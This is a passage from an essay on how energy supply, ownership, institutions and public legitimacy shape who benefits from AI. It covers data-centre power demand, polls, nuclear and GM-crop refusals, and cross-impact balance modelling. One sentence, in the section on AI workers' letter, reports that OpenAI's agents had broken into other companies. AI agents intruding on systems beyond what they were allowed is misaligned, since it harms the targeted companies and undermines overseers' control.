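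These findings are compatible if the effect depends on spare capacity, as the IEA argues. A new data centre helps pay for the existing grid if there is spare capacity, but otherwise the utility has to build more. PJM is now short of capacity, so data centres there are probably raising bills, though they account for much less than the whole increase. Regulators also decide how to divide the cost. Texas officials have proposed a standard contract under which a large user would pay the full cost of its own connection.

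### Companies that build their own power stations

A data centre with its own power station doesn't need to wait for a grid connection. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas plant to power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. Satellite images show that developers have started clearing land or building at about a fifth of the American projects the IEA tracks. Generating reliable power on site is expensive, because a site needs 30 to 70% more generating capacity than its own demand.

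PJM's market monitor wants data centres to bring their own new generation, because on-site power protects households from some grid costs. But orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, and utilities need the same turbines, so the owners of turbine factories collect part of the surplus that power stations would have earned. On-site power also favours the richest AI companies, because small developers can seldom afford a private power station.

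### The Texas pause

On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered state regulators to audit data centres that wanted to join the grid and to connect no more of them until the audit was complete. TPR's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) reports that large users had asked for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand. About 90% of the requests came from data centres. Developers had to disclose how much power and water they expected to use, what tax breaks they received and who controlled each project.

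Data-centre companies answered regulators' questions far more often when threatened with losing a connection. Only 28 of 377 companies had replied to earlier questions about water and power, according to Jacobs, in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that 95% of projects responded to the audit. The public may not see many of the answers, though. ERCOT, which runs the state's main grid, asked more than 400 projects for permission to publish theirs, and by early December only six had agreed.

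Much of the 474 gigawatts may never materialise. In September, ERCOT put projects totalling 66.4 gigawatts in the top tier of its first connection study and left out others totalling 302.2 gigawatts, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. A separate pause on environmental permits ended in November, but as of November 28 there was no public sign that the grid pause had ended. ERCOT's findings were due on December 10. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised a moratorium on data centres when she takes office.

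National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) says the pause might not apply in the roughly 50 counties outside ERCOT's region, or to sites that generate all their own electricity. A company that could afford its own turbines could carry on while smaller competitors waited, so a rule meant to restrain the industry could make it more concentrated.

Refusing electricity is a crude form of control. It can keep a data centre from opening, but officials can't use it to learn whether a running one is designing medicines or cyberattacks, so Plan A relies on inspectors inside. A leader who can cut off a company's electricity can also demand favours for leaving it on. Abbott stopped the approvals with only a letter, although regulators and courts could limit how far a governor takes this.

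### The United States and China

China is expanding its electricity supply much faster than the United States. Official figures show that China added about 430 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, and the United States about 50. Wind and solar made up most of the additions in both countries. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* reports an IEA forecast that China's yearly demand will rise about 2,600 TWh by 2030, roughly what the European Union uses now.

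Data centres account for a much larger share of this growth in the United States than in China. In the IEA's Base Case, their electricity use rises between 2024 and 2030 by about 240 TWh in the United States and about 175 TWh in China. That is around half of American demand growth this decade, according to Semafor's *Global electricity demand to surge through 2030, report finds* (2026), but only about 7% of China's. The Trump administration has pushed to keep old coal plants open to meet the demand. Chinese data centres are less likely to compete with households and factories for power, although local grids can still reach capacity.

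China is short of advanced chips instead, and by Segal's figures has about a fifth as much AI computing power as the United States. In the worked example, more of the surplus would go to the owners of power stations and grid connections in the United States, and to the owners of chips in China.

Cheap power can partly make up for inefficient chips. If a Chinese chip needed 3 kilowatts to do the work of the 1-kilowatt chip in the example, running it would cost only 20 cents more per hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. But extra power can't replace chips that China is unable to make or buy. China's energy advantage will matter much more if its chip industry catches up.

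### Would cheap energy bring shared abundance?

Sam Altman wrote in his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* that with abundant intelligence and energy, and good governance, people could in theory have anything else. His claim depends on good governance as well as on the supply of intelligence and energy.

Cheap electricity alone does little to make AI cheap. For an AI chip that costs $2.13 an hour to own and run, electricity at 13 cents per kilowatt-hour accounts for 13 cents of that, so halving the price of electricity would cut the total by only about 3%. Having enough power matters more for AI than having cheap power, unless chips become so cheap that electricity is most of the cost.

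Energy matters more for physical goods, because steel, fertiliser and desalinated water take a lot of it. How much energy a society needs depends on what it counts as plenty. In 2020, Joel Millward-Hopkins and colleagues estimated that the world could give everyone decent housing, food, healthcare and transport in 2050 with less than 40% of the energy it was using at the time of the study. That would require the best technology everywhere and far more equal consumption. Modest shared abundance therefore doesn't need much new energy, though producing any good on demand, as the replicators in *Star Trek* do, would probably take a lot.

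Cheap energy benefits customers only if chips and good models are also plentiful and customers have money to spend. In 2024, data centres used about 540 kilowatt-hours per person in the United States and less than one in Africa. By 2030, the IEA expects more than 1,200 in the United States and slightly under two in Africa, so the relative gap would be almost as wide even if the world total doubled.

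Plentiful electricity doesn't spread political control either. China has built more generating capacity than any other country, and this hasn't led the Communist Party to share power. Scarce electricity doesn't have to enrich only a few people. If the public owned the power stations, or the government taxed their windfall, the 90 cents in the example could pay for schools or lower household bills.

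### The post-growth objection

Post-growth economists think rich countries should stop treating economic growth as a goal. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) apply this view to AI in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. They argue that economic activity is closely tied to the use of energy and materials, so explosive growth could be catastrophic for the environment even if everyone shared in it.

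More efficient machines may not prevent this, because of the rebound effect. When something takes less energy, it gets cheaper and people use more of it. The economist William Stanley Jevons noticed in 1865 that better steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. AI seems to fit the pattern, since the electricity use of AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025 while the energy per task fell steeply. But AI also became more capable, so people might have used much more of it anyway.

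O'Neill and colleagues want societies to aim for enough, which means meeting everyone's needs within environmental limits and pushing no single goal to an extreme. They suggest capping the energy or computing power that data centres may use, or heavily taxing the environmental damage they cause. They also want the public or workers to own AI companies, because redistributing income alone would leave differences in wealth, and therefore in power.

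The environmental argument is strongest if AI makes the economy grow explosively. At the 18% a year in Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, output would be about 27 times as large after 20 years. Keeping resource use constant would require each unit of energy and materials to produce about 27 times as much. The argument is much weaker in the IEA's cases. The agency expects emissions from data centres to double by 2035 but to remain about 2% of the electricity sector's total. In every case in its *Energy supply for AI*, renewables meet most of the extra demand.

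Other parts of the argument are more doubtful. O'Neill and colleagues say that developing AI in an economy devoted to growth would train it to pursue growth, but developers train models to predict text and complete tasks, not to raise GDP. The claim that extra income adds little to wellbeing once people have met their needs is also disputed. Matthew Killingsworth, Daniel Kahneman and Barbara Mellers found in 2023 that most people's happiness kept rising with income well beyond that point, though each extra dollar mattered less.

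A cap on energy would create the same scarcity income as a shortage. If a government gave free permits to existing AI companies, the companies would keep that income and gain protection from new competitors. If it auctioned the permits, as governments do with computing power in Plan A, the public would receive much of the income.

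## What does legitimacy decide?

A cap on energy use, a public wealth fund and a treaty on AI all fail if enough people refuse to comply. People may comply because they fear the police, gain from the arrangement or see no alternative. They may also comply because they regard the people in charge as legitimate, that is, as having a right to their position.

### Is legitimacy only a belief?

Max Weber argued in the early twentieth century that rulers, besides using force and appealing to self-interest, always encourage the belief that they rule rightfully, whether because of tradition, the law or their own extraordinary qualities. He thought this belief mattered most among a ruler's own staff. A king with loyal officials and soldiers can govern subjects who despise him, at least for a while.

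The political theorist David Beetham objected in *The Legitimation of Power* (1991) that, on Weber's definition, a ruler could become legitimate by running an effective propaganda ministry. Beetham instead judged legitimacy by whether rulers gained and use their power according to the rules, whether people can justify those rules by beliefs that rulers and ruled share, and whether the ruled show their consent through actions such as voting.

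Britain's poll tax met only some of these conditions. An elected parliament lawfully approved it, but it charged most adults in an area the same amount, rich or poor, and many people thought this was unfair. Millions refused to pay when it reached England and Wales in 1990. Councils had to take huge numbers of people to court, and the government replaced the tax in 1993.

AI makes Beetham's objection more pressing. If hundreds of millions of people ask the same few AI systems about politics every day, the owners of those systems could gradually persuade them that the owners deserve their power. A pollster would then find that people accepted the arrangement, but their acceptance would be poor evidence that the owners deserved their power.

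The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two kinds of legitimacy. People may accept a decision because they had a part in making it (input legitimacy) or because it works well for them (output legitimacy). Democratic governments usually need both. A government with very productive machines might keep people's consent almost entirely through output legitimacy, as in Hadshar's imagined United States, where voters keep getting richer and so accept rule by a few.

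China's government already relies heavily on results for its legitimacy. Researchers at Harvard's Ash Center surveyed more than 31,000 Chinese people between 2003 and 2016 and found that satisfaction with the central government rose from 86% to 93%. Some respondents probably overstated their satisfaction out of caution. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick later used a method that hides each person's answer and found support between 50 and 70%, which is still high for leaders whom nobody can vote out.

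Consent that depends on results can disappear when the results get worse. Spain's young democracy survived a rise in unemployment from about 5% in 1977 to more than 20% in 1985, partly because voters could replace the government without giving up democracy. A dictator who promised prosperity doesn't give people that option. But rulers whose machines kept producing might never face the bad years in which people tend to demand a say in government.

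### What does acceptance change?

Rulers need less enforcement when people accept their authority, because people who think a law is rightful mostly obey it without supervision. The psychologist Tom Tyler surveyed 1,575 people in Chicago in the 1980s and found that their view of the authorities' legitimacy was a better predictor of whether they obeyed the law than their fear of getting caught.

Taxing AI might require less of this goodwill than taxing wages or homes. In a Danish experiment published in 2011, Henrik Kleven and colleagues found that people hardly cheated on income that employers and banks had reported to the tax office, but cheated a good deal on income they reported themselves. A government that raised most of its money from a few AI companies would depend more on good information about those companies than on millions of willing taxpayers.

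Legitimacy probably matters more for keeping redistribution going. Franklin Roosevelt insisted that American workers pay into their own state pensions, so that they would feel entitled to the money and "no damn politician" could scrap the scheme. It has lasted about 90 years. An AI dividend couldn't depend on wage contributions if few people earned wages, so its supporters would need another justification that most people found fair. They might argue that companies trained their models on everybody's writing.

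Public refusal to accept a technology can block it even if it works, because its developers need sites, permits and customers. Nuclear power and genetically modified crops both met this kind of resistance.

### Nuclear power: refusal or cost?

Austria had already built a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf when it held a referendum on 5 November 1978. About 50.5% voted against switching it on, a margin of fewer than 30,000 votes, and it never produced any nuclear power. Cost can't explain this, since the builders had already spent most of the money. But Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he would resign if he lost, which gave his opponents a reason to vote no, and in such a close vote that may have made the difference.

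Germany also gave up working reactors because the public opposed them. In 2010 it had 17, which produced about 22% of its electricity, and Angela Merkel's government extended their lives. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, and large protests at home, the same government closed eight of them and set deadlines for the rest. The last three shut in April 2023, even though a poll for the broadcaster ARD found that by then 59% of Germans thought the exit was wrong.

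In the United States, cost was a bigger factor. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, and orders had collapsed before the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than utilities had expected, and construction costs had soared. Opponents added to those costs by winning delays and stricter safety rules, so the effects of cost and opposition are hard to separate completely. But costs can also rise without much opposition. Two new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia had strong political support and still opened about seven years late, in 2023 and 2024, at a total cost of around $35 billion, up from a planned $14 billion.

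France's nuclear programme shows that a determined state can build without first seeking the public's consent. Prime Minister Pierre Messmer announced the huge programme in 1974 without a vote in parliament. Protests followed, and a demonstrator died at one in 1977, but by 1990 reactors supplied about three-quarters of the country's electricity. The programme later became fairly popular, which fits Scharpf's idea that good results can earn consent after the fact.

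### Modified crops: refusal or trade?

British supermarkets began selling tomato purée from genetically modified tomatoes in 1996. The tins were labelled as modified and were cheaper than ordinary purée, and customers bought about 1.8 million of them. In March 1996, after years of assurances that beef was safe, the British government admitted that people were probably catching a fatal brain disease from infected beef, and many Europeans stopped believing officials about food. Campaigners took up the issue of modified food, attitudes changed, and by 1999 the main British supermarkets were removing modified ingredients from their own brands.

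From October 1998 to May 2004, the European Union approved no new genetically modified crops. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the delay had broken trade rules. The EU resumed approvals, mostly for imports, but European farmers still grow only one modified crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize planted mostly in Spain. A 2015 law allowed member countries to ban cultivation without proving a danger to health or the environment, and 19 did so for all or part of their territory. Farmers elsewhere plant about 200 million hectares of modified crops.

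Some economists think commercial interests explain much of this. Kym Anderson and Lee Ann Jackson argued that strict rules protected European farmers from American competitors who would gain more from the new seeds. Gregory Graff and David Zilberman pointed out that Europe's chemical companies sold the pesticides that some modified crops made unnecessary.

Imports of animal feed help distinguish between the explanations. Europe still buys tens of millions of tonnes of soya a year, most of it genetically modified, because livestock farmers would lose money without the cheap feed. Meat from the animals needs no special label, so shoppers can't tell which meat to refuse. Public refusal therefore succeeded where shoppers could identify the product and few European businesses lost money.

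### What do people think of AI?

Americans have become wary of AI. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), published by Our World in Data, compared five American surveys that recruited people at random. All five found more negative than positive views. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and 9% were more excited than concerned. That ratio is now more than five to one, up from about two to one in 2021.

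Other countries are less uniformly negative. In Gallup's 2026 poll of 37 countries, positive feelings about AI were more common than negative ones in 34 (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Pew's own survey of 37 countries found that a median of 46% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, while 9% expected it to add jobs (Southern, 2026, *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds*). These findings are compatible because people may enjoy using AI and still expect it to put others out of work. A median of 40% of people in high-income countries were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 31% in middle-income countries (Pew Research Center, 2026, *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries*).

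These questions are about the technology, but legitimacy concerns the people who control it. In November 2026, 33% of Americans had confidence in technology leaders, the lowest figure for any group in Pew Research Center's *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (2026). Trust in governments varies widely across the 25 countries in Pew's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025). The share of people who trusted their own country to regulate AI ranged from 89% in India to 22% in Greece. In the United States, 44% did and 47% didn't. A median of 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China, the two countries with most of the advanced systems.

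These opinions may be shallow. In many countries, at least a fifth of people don't know how AI will affect jobs, and Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026) warns that opinion "may still be taking shape". Among Swedes under 35, the share who were mainly concerned rose from 24% to 45% in a single year, according to Pew Research Center's *What do young people around the world think about AI?* (2026). Answers also depend on how the question is worded. Roser cites a poll in which 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but in the October poll described in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, only 33% saw a high risk of extinction. In the same poll, 57% called AI bad for society, yet half said it was good for them personally. Like the people who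 bought the tomato purée, people who hold both views may keep using AI until somebody gives them a strong reason to stop.

The American trend is harder to dismiss, because Pew has asked nearly the same question for five years and concern has risen in every age group. It is still uncertain whether people care enough to act.

### Refusing data centres

Local opposition blocked or delayed US data centre projects worth about $156 billion in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Community Resistance Emerges as Major Obstacle to US Data Center Expansion* (2026), which uses figures from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence firm 10a Labs. It blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* (2026) reports another 45 projects in the second quarter. The number of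 opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 843.

The 2026 figures total $198 billion over six months, but they overstate how much opponents have stopped, because they count delayed projects the same as cancelled ones and developers can often build elsewhere. An earlier Data Center Watch report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, lists $18 billion of projects that opponents blocked over two years and $46 billion that they delayed. If the proportions were the same in early 2026, opponents blocked about $56 billion of the $198 billion. The largest technology companies planned to invest $745 billion over the whole year.

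On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states considered 41 local measures on data centres and chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) quotes a campaign group's estimate that technology companies and their allies outspent the local campaigns by about 100 to 1. Even if the real ratio was much lower, the side that spent more lost nearly all of these votes.

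The measures were often narrower than the headlines suggested. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) explains that many apply only to sites above about 25 megawatts, which still allows an ordinary data centre, or last only for a limited time, such as 180 days. State law often protects projects that already have approval. Owners of existing data centres may even gain, because they will face fewer new competitors and can charge higher rents.

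Most opponents also worry about electricity bills, water, noise and the value of their homes rather than AI itself, so a developer who solved those problems might win many of them over. A town can refuse a building, but its residents have no similar vote on how a company trains a model or whom it sells to. People find it much harder to refuse the parts of the business they can't see, as with animal feed in Europe.

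Higher officials can also overrule local opinion. Maine's governor vetoed a statewide moratorium, as MultiState reports. In Texas, Governor Abbott paused new grid connections but still lost the election to a candidate who wanted a full moratorium. But Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026), written before that election, notes limited evidence that data centres consistently decide who wins.

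Research on American politics partly supports the view that ordinary voters are easy to ignore. In a 2014 study of 1,779 policy questions, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page found that average citizens' preferences had almost no effect on policy once they controlled for what the rich and organised interests wanted. Critics replied that the middle class and the rich agree on most issues, so average citizens often get what they want anyway. But the two groups may disagree about AI, and rich donors have become more important. In *Democracy in an Age of Powermaxxing*, Krugman puts billionaires' share of campaign spending in 2024 at almost 20%.

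### The staff and the accord

Weber's point about staff suggests that AI companies should worry about their own employees. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into other companies, more than 1,200 people at the leading AI developers published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324 signatures, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist.

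*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explains that the signers wanted only the means to slow down if it became necessary. OpenAI published a supportive statement. Employees have sometimes gone further. In 2018, about 4,000 Google workers signed a petition against a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage, and around a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in 2025. Staff can evidently change what a company does, but only while they keep up the pressure and the company needs them.

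Two months after the letter, on 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, which is the main complaint about it. Trump described it as "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported.

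Earlier events give critics a reason to doubt moral obligations of this kind. In May 2026 the White House invited AI executives to watch Trump sign an order to set up a voluntary process. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, report that a few last-minute calls were enough to stop it. The accord at least gives the public a promise to hold the companies to, and an honest auditor could expose a company that broke it. But by Beetham's standards it adds little legitimacy, because the companies and the president consented to it while the people who will live with the results had no part in it.

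### Asking people first

Some governments have tried to earn consent by letting ordinary people take part in decisions. In a citizens' assembly, organisers choose people at random, much as jurors are chosen, and give them time to hear evidence and agree on recommendations.

South Korea used a similar method for nuclear power in 2017. President Moon Jae-in had promised to stop building two reactors, and his government paused the work and asked 471 citizens to decide. In an initial survey, 37% of the public wanted to resume construction and many were undecided. After a month of study and discussion, 59.5% of the participants voted to resume. Most also wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power. The government accepted both conclusions, even though resuming construction went against the president's promise.

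France had a worse experience, which illustrates how a government can lose consent by asking people for proposals and then ignoring them. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate convention "without a filter", and in 2020 the members gave him 149. He rejected three immediately, and his government weakened or dropped many others. In 2021 the members gave the government's response an average grade of 3.3 out of 10.

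Taiwan has gone furthest in turning public advice on AI into law. In March 2024, 447 randomly chosen people met online to discuss fraudulent advertisements, many of which used AI-generated images of celebrities. They wanted platforms to verify advertisers and share responsibility for victims' losses. The legislature passed a law along these lines in July.

AI companies have also asked the public about their models, with smaller effects. In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the resulting rules, and later added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its Claude 3 models. OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people in several countries in 2025 and revised parts of its rules for how models should behave. Both companies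 chose the questions and decided which answers to use. Neither asked participants how fast it should develop more powerful systems, or who should own them.

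## Which combinations of ownership, institutions, energy and legitimacy hold together?

Ownership, institutions, energy and legitimacy affect one another. Voters who can remove a government can press it to share out the income from AI, and a town that trusts a power company is more likely to let it build. Some combinations may therefore not last. If a few people own the machines but the courts are still independent, the owners may weaken the courts or be restrained by them. Planners could prepare for fewer than 16 futures if they knew which combinations would undermine themselves.

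Cross-impact balance analysis is a method for finding the combinations that could last. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle of the University of Stuttgart developed it in 2001 and published it in 2006. More than 100 studies have used it, according to *Pathways for socio-economic system transitions expressed as a Markov chain* (Schweizer, Jamieson-Lane et al., 2023).

### How the method works

Experts choose the variables and a few possible states for each. They then judge how much each state of one variable promotes or hinders each state of another, usually on a scale from −3 to +3. To test a combination of one state per variable, the analyst adds up the scores from those states for every possible state of each variable. The combination passes if each variable's chosen state scores at least as high as its alternatives.

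Morphological analysis removes only combinations that contain an impossible pair. Cross-impact balance analysis can also reject a combination in which every pair is possible, because several weak influences can add up to a strong one.

*Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) illustrates this with five people who can each approve of a statement, reject it or be indifferent, which makes 3^5 = 243 combinations of opinion. Some of the five listen to each other, and one of them, Ray, tends to take the opposite view to Max. Only two combinations pass. In one, nobody has an opinion. In the other, Nancy and Max approve of the statement while Tom, Ray and Helen reject it. Tom and Ray hold the same opinion in both cases. Neither influences the other directly, but Ray influences Helen, who influences Tom. People who think about variables two at a time easily miss chains like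 this.

### A worked example

In this example, ownership (O) is broad or narrow, institutions (I) are accountable or unaccountable, energy (E) is plentiful or scarce, and people grant or withhold legitimacy (L). The better state counts as +1 and the worse as −1. Plentiful energy stands for cheap goods in general, which assumes machines exist to make them. All the scores are illustrative judgements, and no expert panel produced them.

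| Push on | Formula | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | 2I + E | An accountable government can buy shares for the public. Plentiful energy shrinks the windfall that owners of power stations receive. |
| Institutions | 2O + L | Very rich owners can buy political influence. People who accept the rules will defend them. |
| Energy | I + 2L | Accountable regulators share the costs of new supply fairly. An unwilling public can block power stations. |
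| Legitimacy | O + I + 3E | People accept a system that gives them a stake and a say, but cheap goods matter most to them. |

The 2 in the ownership formula means that accountable institutions add 2 to the score for broad ownership and subtract 2 from the score for narrow ownership. Unaccountable institutions do the reverse. A combination passes if the push on each variable has the same sign as the variable itself. The table shows this test for six of the 16 combinations.

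| O, I, E, L | Push on O | Push on I | Push on E | Push on L | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +, +, +, + | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | Passes |
| −, −, +, + | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | Passes |
| +, +, −, − | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | Passes |
| −, −, −, − | −3 | −3 | −3 | −5 | Passes |
| −, +, +, + | 3 | −1 | 3 | 3 | Fails on O and I |
| +, +, −, + | 1 | 3 | 3 | −1 | Fails on E and L |

The other ten fail too. Institutions have a weight of 2 in the ownership formula and energy has a weight of 1, so ownership always follows institutions. Institutions always follow ownership for the same reason, so any combination in which the two differ must fail. Energy and legitimacy must also match, because legitimacy outweighs institutions in the energy formula, and energy's weight of 3 is more than ownership and institutions can muster together. That leaves four futures:

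- **Shared plenty:** ownership is broad, institutions are accountable, energy is plentiful and people accept the system.
- **Plenty under narrow control:** a few people own the machines and answer to nobody, but energy is plentiful and people accept the system.
- **Shared scarcity:** ownership is broad and institutions are accountable, but energy is scarce and people withhold their consent.
- **Scarcity under narrow control:** a few people own the machines and answer to nobody, energy is scarce and people withhold their consent.

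The four look a lot like Frase's societies, but this doesn't confirm his grid, because the scores tied ownership to institutions and energy to legitimacy from the start. Frase's version of equal scarcity would also need people to accept their rations. That combination, in the last row of the table, fails partly because the formulas assume that a willing public can always get more energy. The example can't represent a society that deliberately caps its energy use, as post-growth economists recommend.

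### Do cheap goods buy consent?

If energy's effect on legitimacy is 1 instead of 3, the push on legitimacy is O + I + E. Under narrow control with plenty, that push is −1 − 1 + 1 = −1, so people withhold their consent despite the cheap goods. The push on energy then becomes −1 − 2 = −3, so energy becomes scarce and the society ends in scarcity under narrow control.

Shared scarcity disappears too. The push on legitimacy is 1 + 1 − 1 = +1, so people accept the system even though energy is short. With their support the push on energy rises to 3, and the society moves to shared plenty. Only the all-plus and all-minus combinations survive. The number of coherent futures in this example therefore depends on one judgement, whether cheap goods buy consent. (At a score of 2, the two mixed futures survive on a tie, which Weimer-Jehle calls marginal consistency.)

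Using one number for this effect combines two separate questions, whether plenty can win over people who have no stake and no say, and whether scarcity can turn people against a system in which they have both. Suppose that plenty adds 3 to legitimacy but scarcity subtracts only 1. The combination in which people accept narrow control under plenty then holds together, since −1 − 1 + 3 = +1. The combination in which people reject a shared system under scarcity doesn't, since 1 + 1 − 1 = +1 means they would accept it. If plenty instead adds 1 and scarcity subtracts 3, both totals are −1, so the second combination holds together and the first doesn't.

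China's government has won a lot of support through good results, and Spain's young democracy survived mass unemployment. If both patterns held for AI, the mixed future to plan for would be abundance controlled by a few people. But this evidence comes from only two countries, and machines did not do most of the work in either.

The mixed futures are also sensitive to the other scores because they pass by only one point on every variable, while shared plenty and scarcity under narrow control pass by at least three. For example, if contented people were much more willing to demand rights, legitimacy's effect on institutions might be 3 instead of 1. The push on institutions under narrow control with plenty would then be −2 + 3 = +1, and the rulers would have to become accountable.

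### How well does the evidence support the scores?

Of the nine scores in the example, the one for legitimacy's effect on energy is among the best supported, at least for its direction. Voters stopped Austria's nuclear power station and restricted American data centres. The size of the effect is less certain, because cost mattered more than opposition in the American nuclear industry.

Some historical evidence also suggests that institutions and ownership affect legitimacy. Spain's experience fits the idea that people tolerate more from a system they can change. Britain's poll tax suggests that people care about a fair share as well as a vote, but a fair tax is only loosely related to broad ownership.

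The strong links between ownership and institutions are much harder to defend. Norway's institutions did turn oil into a fund for all its citizens. But Sweden and the United States have both very concentrated wealth and elections that can remove a government, and under the example's scores that combination can't last. The scores could still be right if the combination lasts only while employers need people's work, but then both scores of 2 are guesses about a kind of society that has never existed.

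Two of the small scores may have the wrong sign. The building programmes in China and France suggest that accountable institutions may slow energy supply. High satisfaction in China hasn't made the Communist Party accountable, so legitimacy may protect unaccountable rulers. Reversing both signs still leaves the same four futures, because each of these effects competes with a larger one.

The estimate of energy's effect on ownership is mostly a guess, because cheap power might only move the surplus from the owners of power stations to the owners of chips. The score of 3 for energy's effect on legitimacy, which matters most to the result, is also a guess. Surveys show that people reward governments for good results, but not whether cheap goods would outweigh the loss of both ownership and accountable institutions.

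### A model with four million worlds

The Cascade Institute applied the method on a much larger scale, in a model of the world with 4.05 million combinations. *Polycrisis Core Model, v3.0* (Homer-Dixon, 2026) reports that the team made 1,832 judgements for the latest version and only 11 combinations passed the test.

The team then changed the variables in each failing combination step by step, in the direction they were pushed, until it reached one of the 11. About 1.67 million combinations, or 41%, lead to Illiberal Blocs, a future with illiberal democracies, high inequality and low growth. Another 17% lead to Mad Max, a general collapse. Only 51,733, or 1.3%, lead to the Hope Attractor, which has strong democracy, low inequality, guided growth and a breakthrough in clean energy.

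In the 2025 version of the model (Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and colleagues, *Polycrisis Core Model*, 2025), all ten stable futures other than Hope leave people worse off. It therefore has no equivalent of plenty under narrow control, and looks more like the worked example after the cut. But it can't settle whether cheap goods would win consent in an automated economy, because its technology variable records only whether the rollout of information technology is limited, managed or unmanaged. The Hope Attractor also combines strong democracy with low inequality because the team's judgements make them compatible, not because anyone has observed that future.

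The mathematics shows that the team's judgements are compatible with a world like the Hope Attractor, but it doesn't test whether those judgements are right. Homer-Dixon therefore claims too much when he calls the attractor "neither speculative nor aspirational" on the grounds that it emerges from the mathematics.

In Weimer-Jehle's example, a higher score means a stronger influence, but in the Cascade Institute's model it means that the team is more confident that the influence exists. A weak effect that the team is sure about can therefore outweigh a powerful but uncertain one. A score of 0 can mean that there is no effect, that opposite effects cancel out, or that the team doesn't know.

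Homer-Dixon and his co-authors admit that their values affect their judgements, but they expect most of their errors to be unbiased and to cancel out. Errors that come from a shared view of politics wouldn't. The team's plan to publish every score with a justification is a better safeguard, because critics could enter their own numbers and see which futures still hold together.

Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, give each strength score in their model of Germany's energy transition a separate confidence rating. They run the model many times, varying the doubtful scores more than the firm ones. Applying this method to the worked example would show how often the mixed futures survive, given what experts believe about consent. But the preprint has not been peer reviewed, and Ross and Ross use one language model to play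 all five experts, so the simulated experts may share blind spots that a panel of real specialists would not.

### Which variable moves first?

Suppose a society has narrow ownership, accountable institutions, plentiful energy and the consent of its people. This combination fails the test in the worked example, and what follows depends on which change comes first. If voters broaden ownership first, the society reaches shared plenty. If the owners weaken the institutions first, it reaches plenty under narrow control. If both change at the same moment, ownership becomes broad while institutions weaken, then both changes reverse, and the cycle repeats forever.

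An analyst therefore has to choose a rule for which variables change at each step. Weimer-Jehle explains that every rule he considers gives the same surviving combinations, but the number of failing combinations that lead to each survivor can differ. Schweizer and colleagues' model of population, income and education has 27 combinations, one of which is a poverty trap with a high population, low income and little education. With the same scores, no other combination leads to the trap when all the inconsistent variables change together, but five others do when the variables change one at a time in a fixed order.

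The percentages for Illiberal Blocs and the Hope Attractor are not probabilities. The number of combinations leading to Hope rose about fivefold between the 2025 and 2026 versions of the Cascade Institute's model, but the team had changed its rule, so the increase doesn't show that the world's prospects improved. Vanessa Schweizer, who later co-wrote the account of the 2025 version, and her colleagues warn that the steps don't necessarily represent how a real system behaves.

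The method also doesn't measure how quickly a failing combination breaks down. It might last six months or sixty years, and Sweden has combined unequal wealth with accountable government for decades. *An approach to extend Cross-Impact Balance method in multiple timespans* (Zhao, 2023) proposes scoring each period separately, finding the future that the most combinations lead to in each, and linking those futures into a path. But Zhao notes that the path could jump from an extremely good future to an extremely bad one between neighbouring periods.

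Schweizer and colleagues advise caution when a model contains variables whose changes can't be undone. In the worked example, institutions can recover as easily as they decay, but a real ruler who had replaced soldiers and officials with loyal machines might be able to ignore any push towards accountability. The two futures under narrow control could then be much harder to leave than the scores imply.

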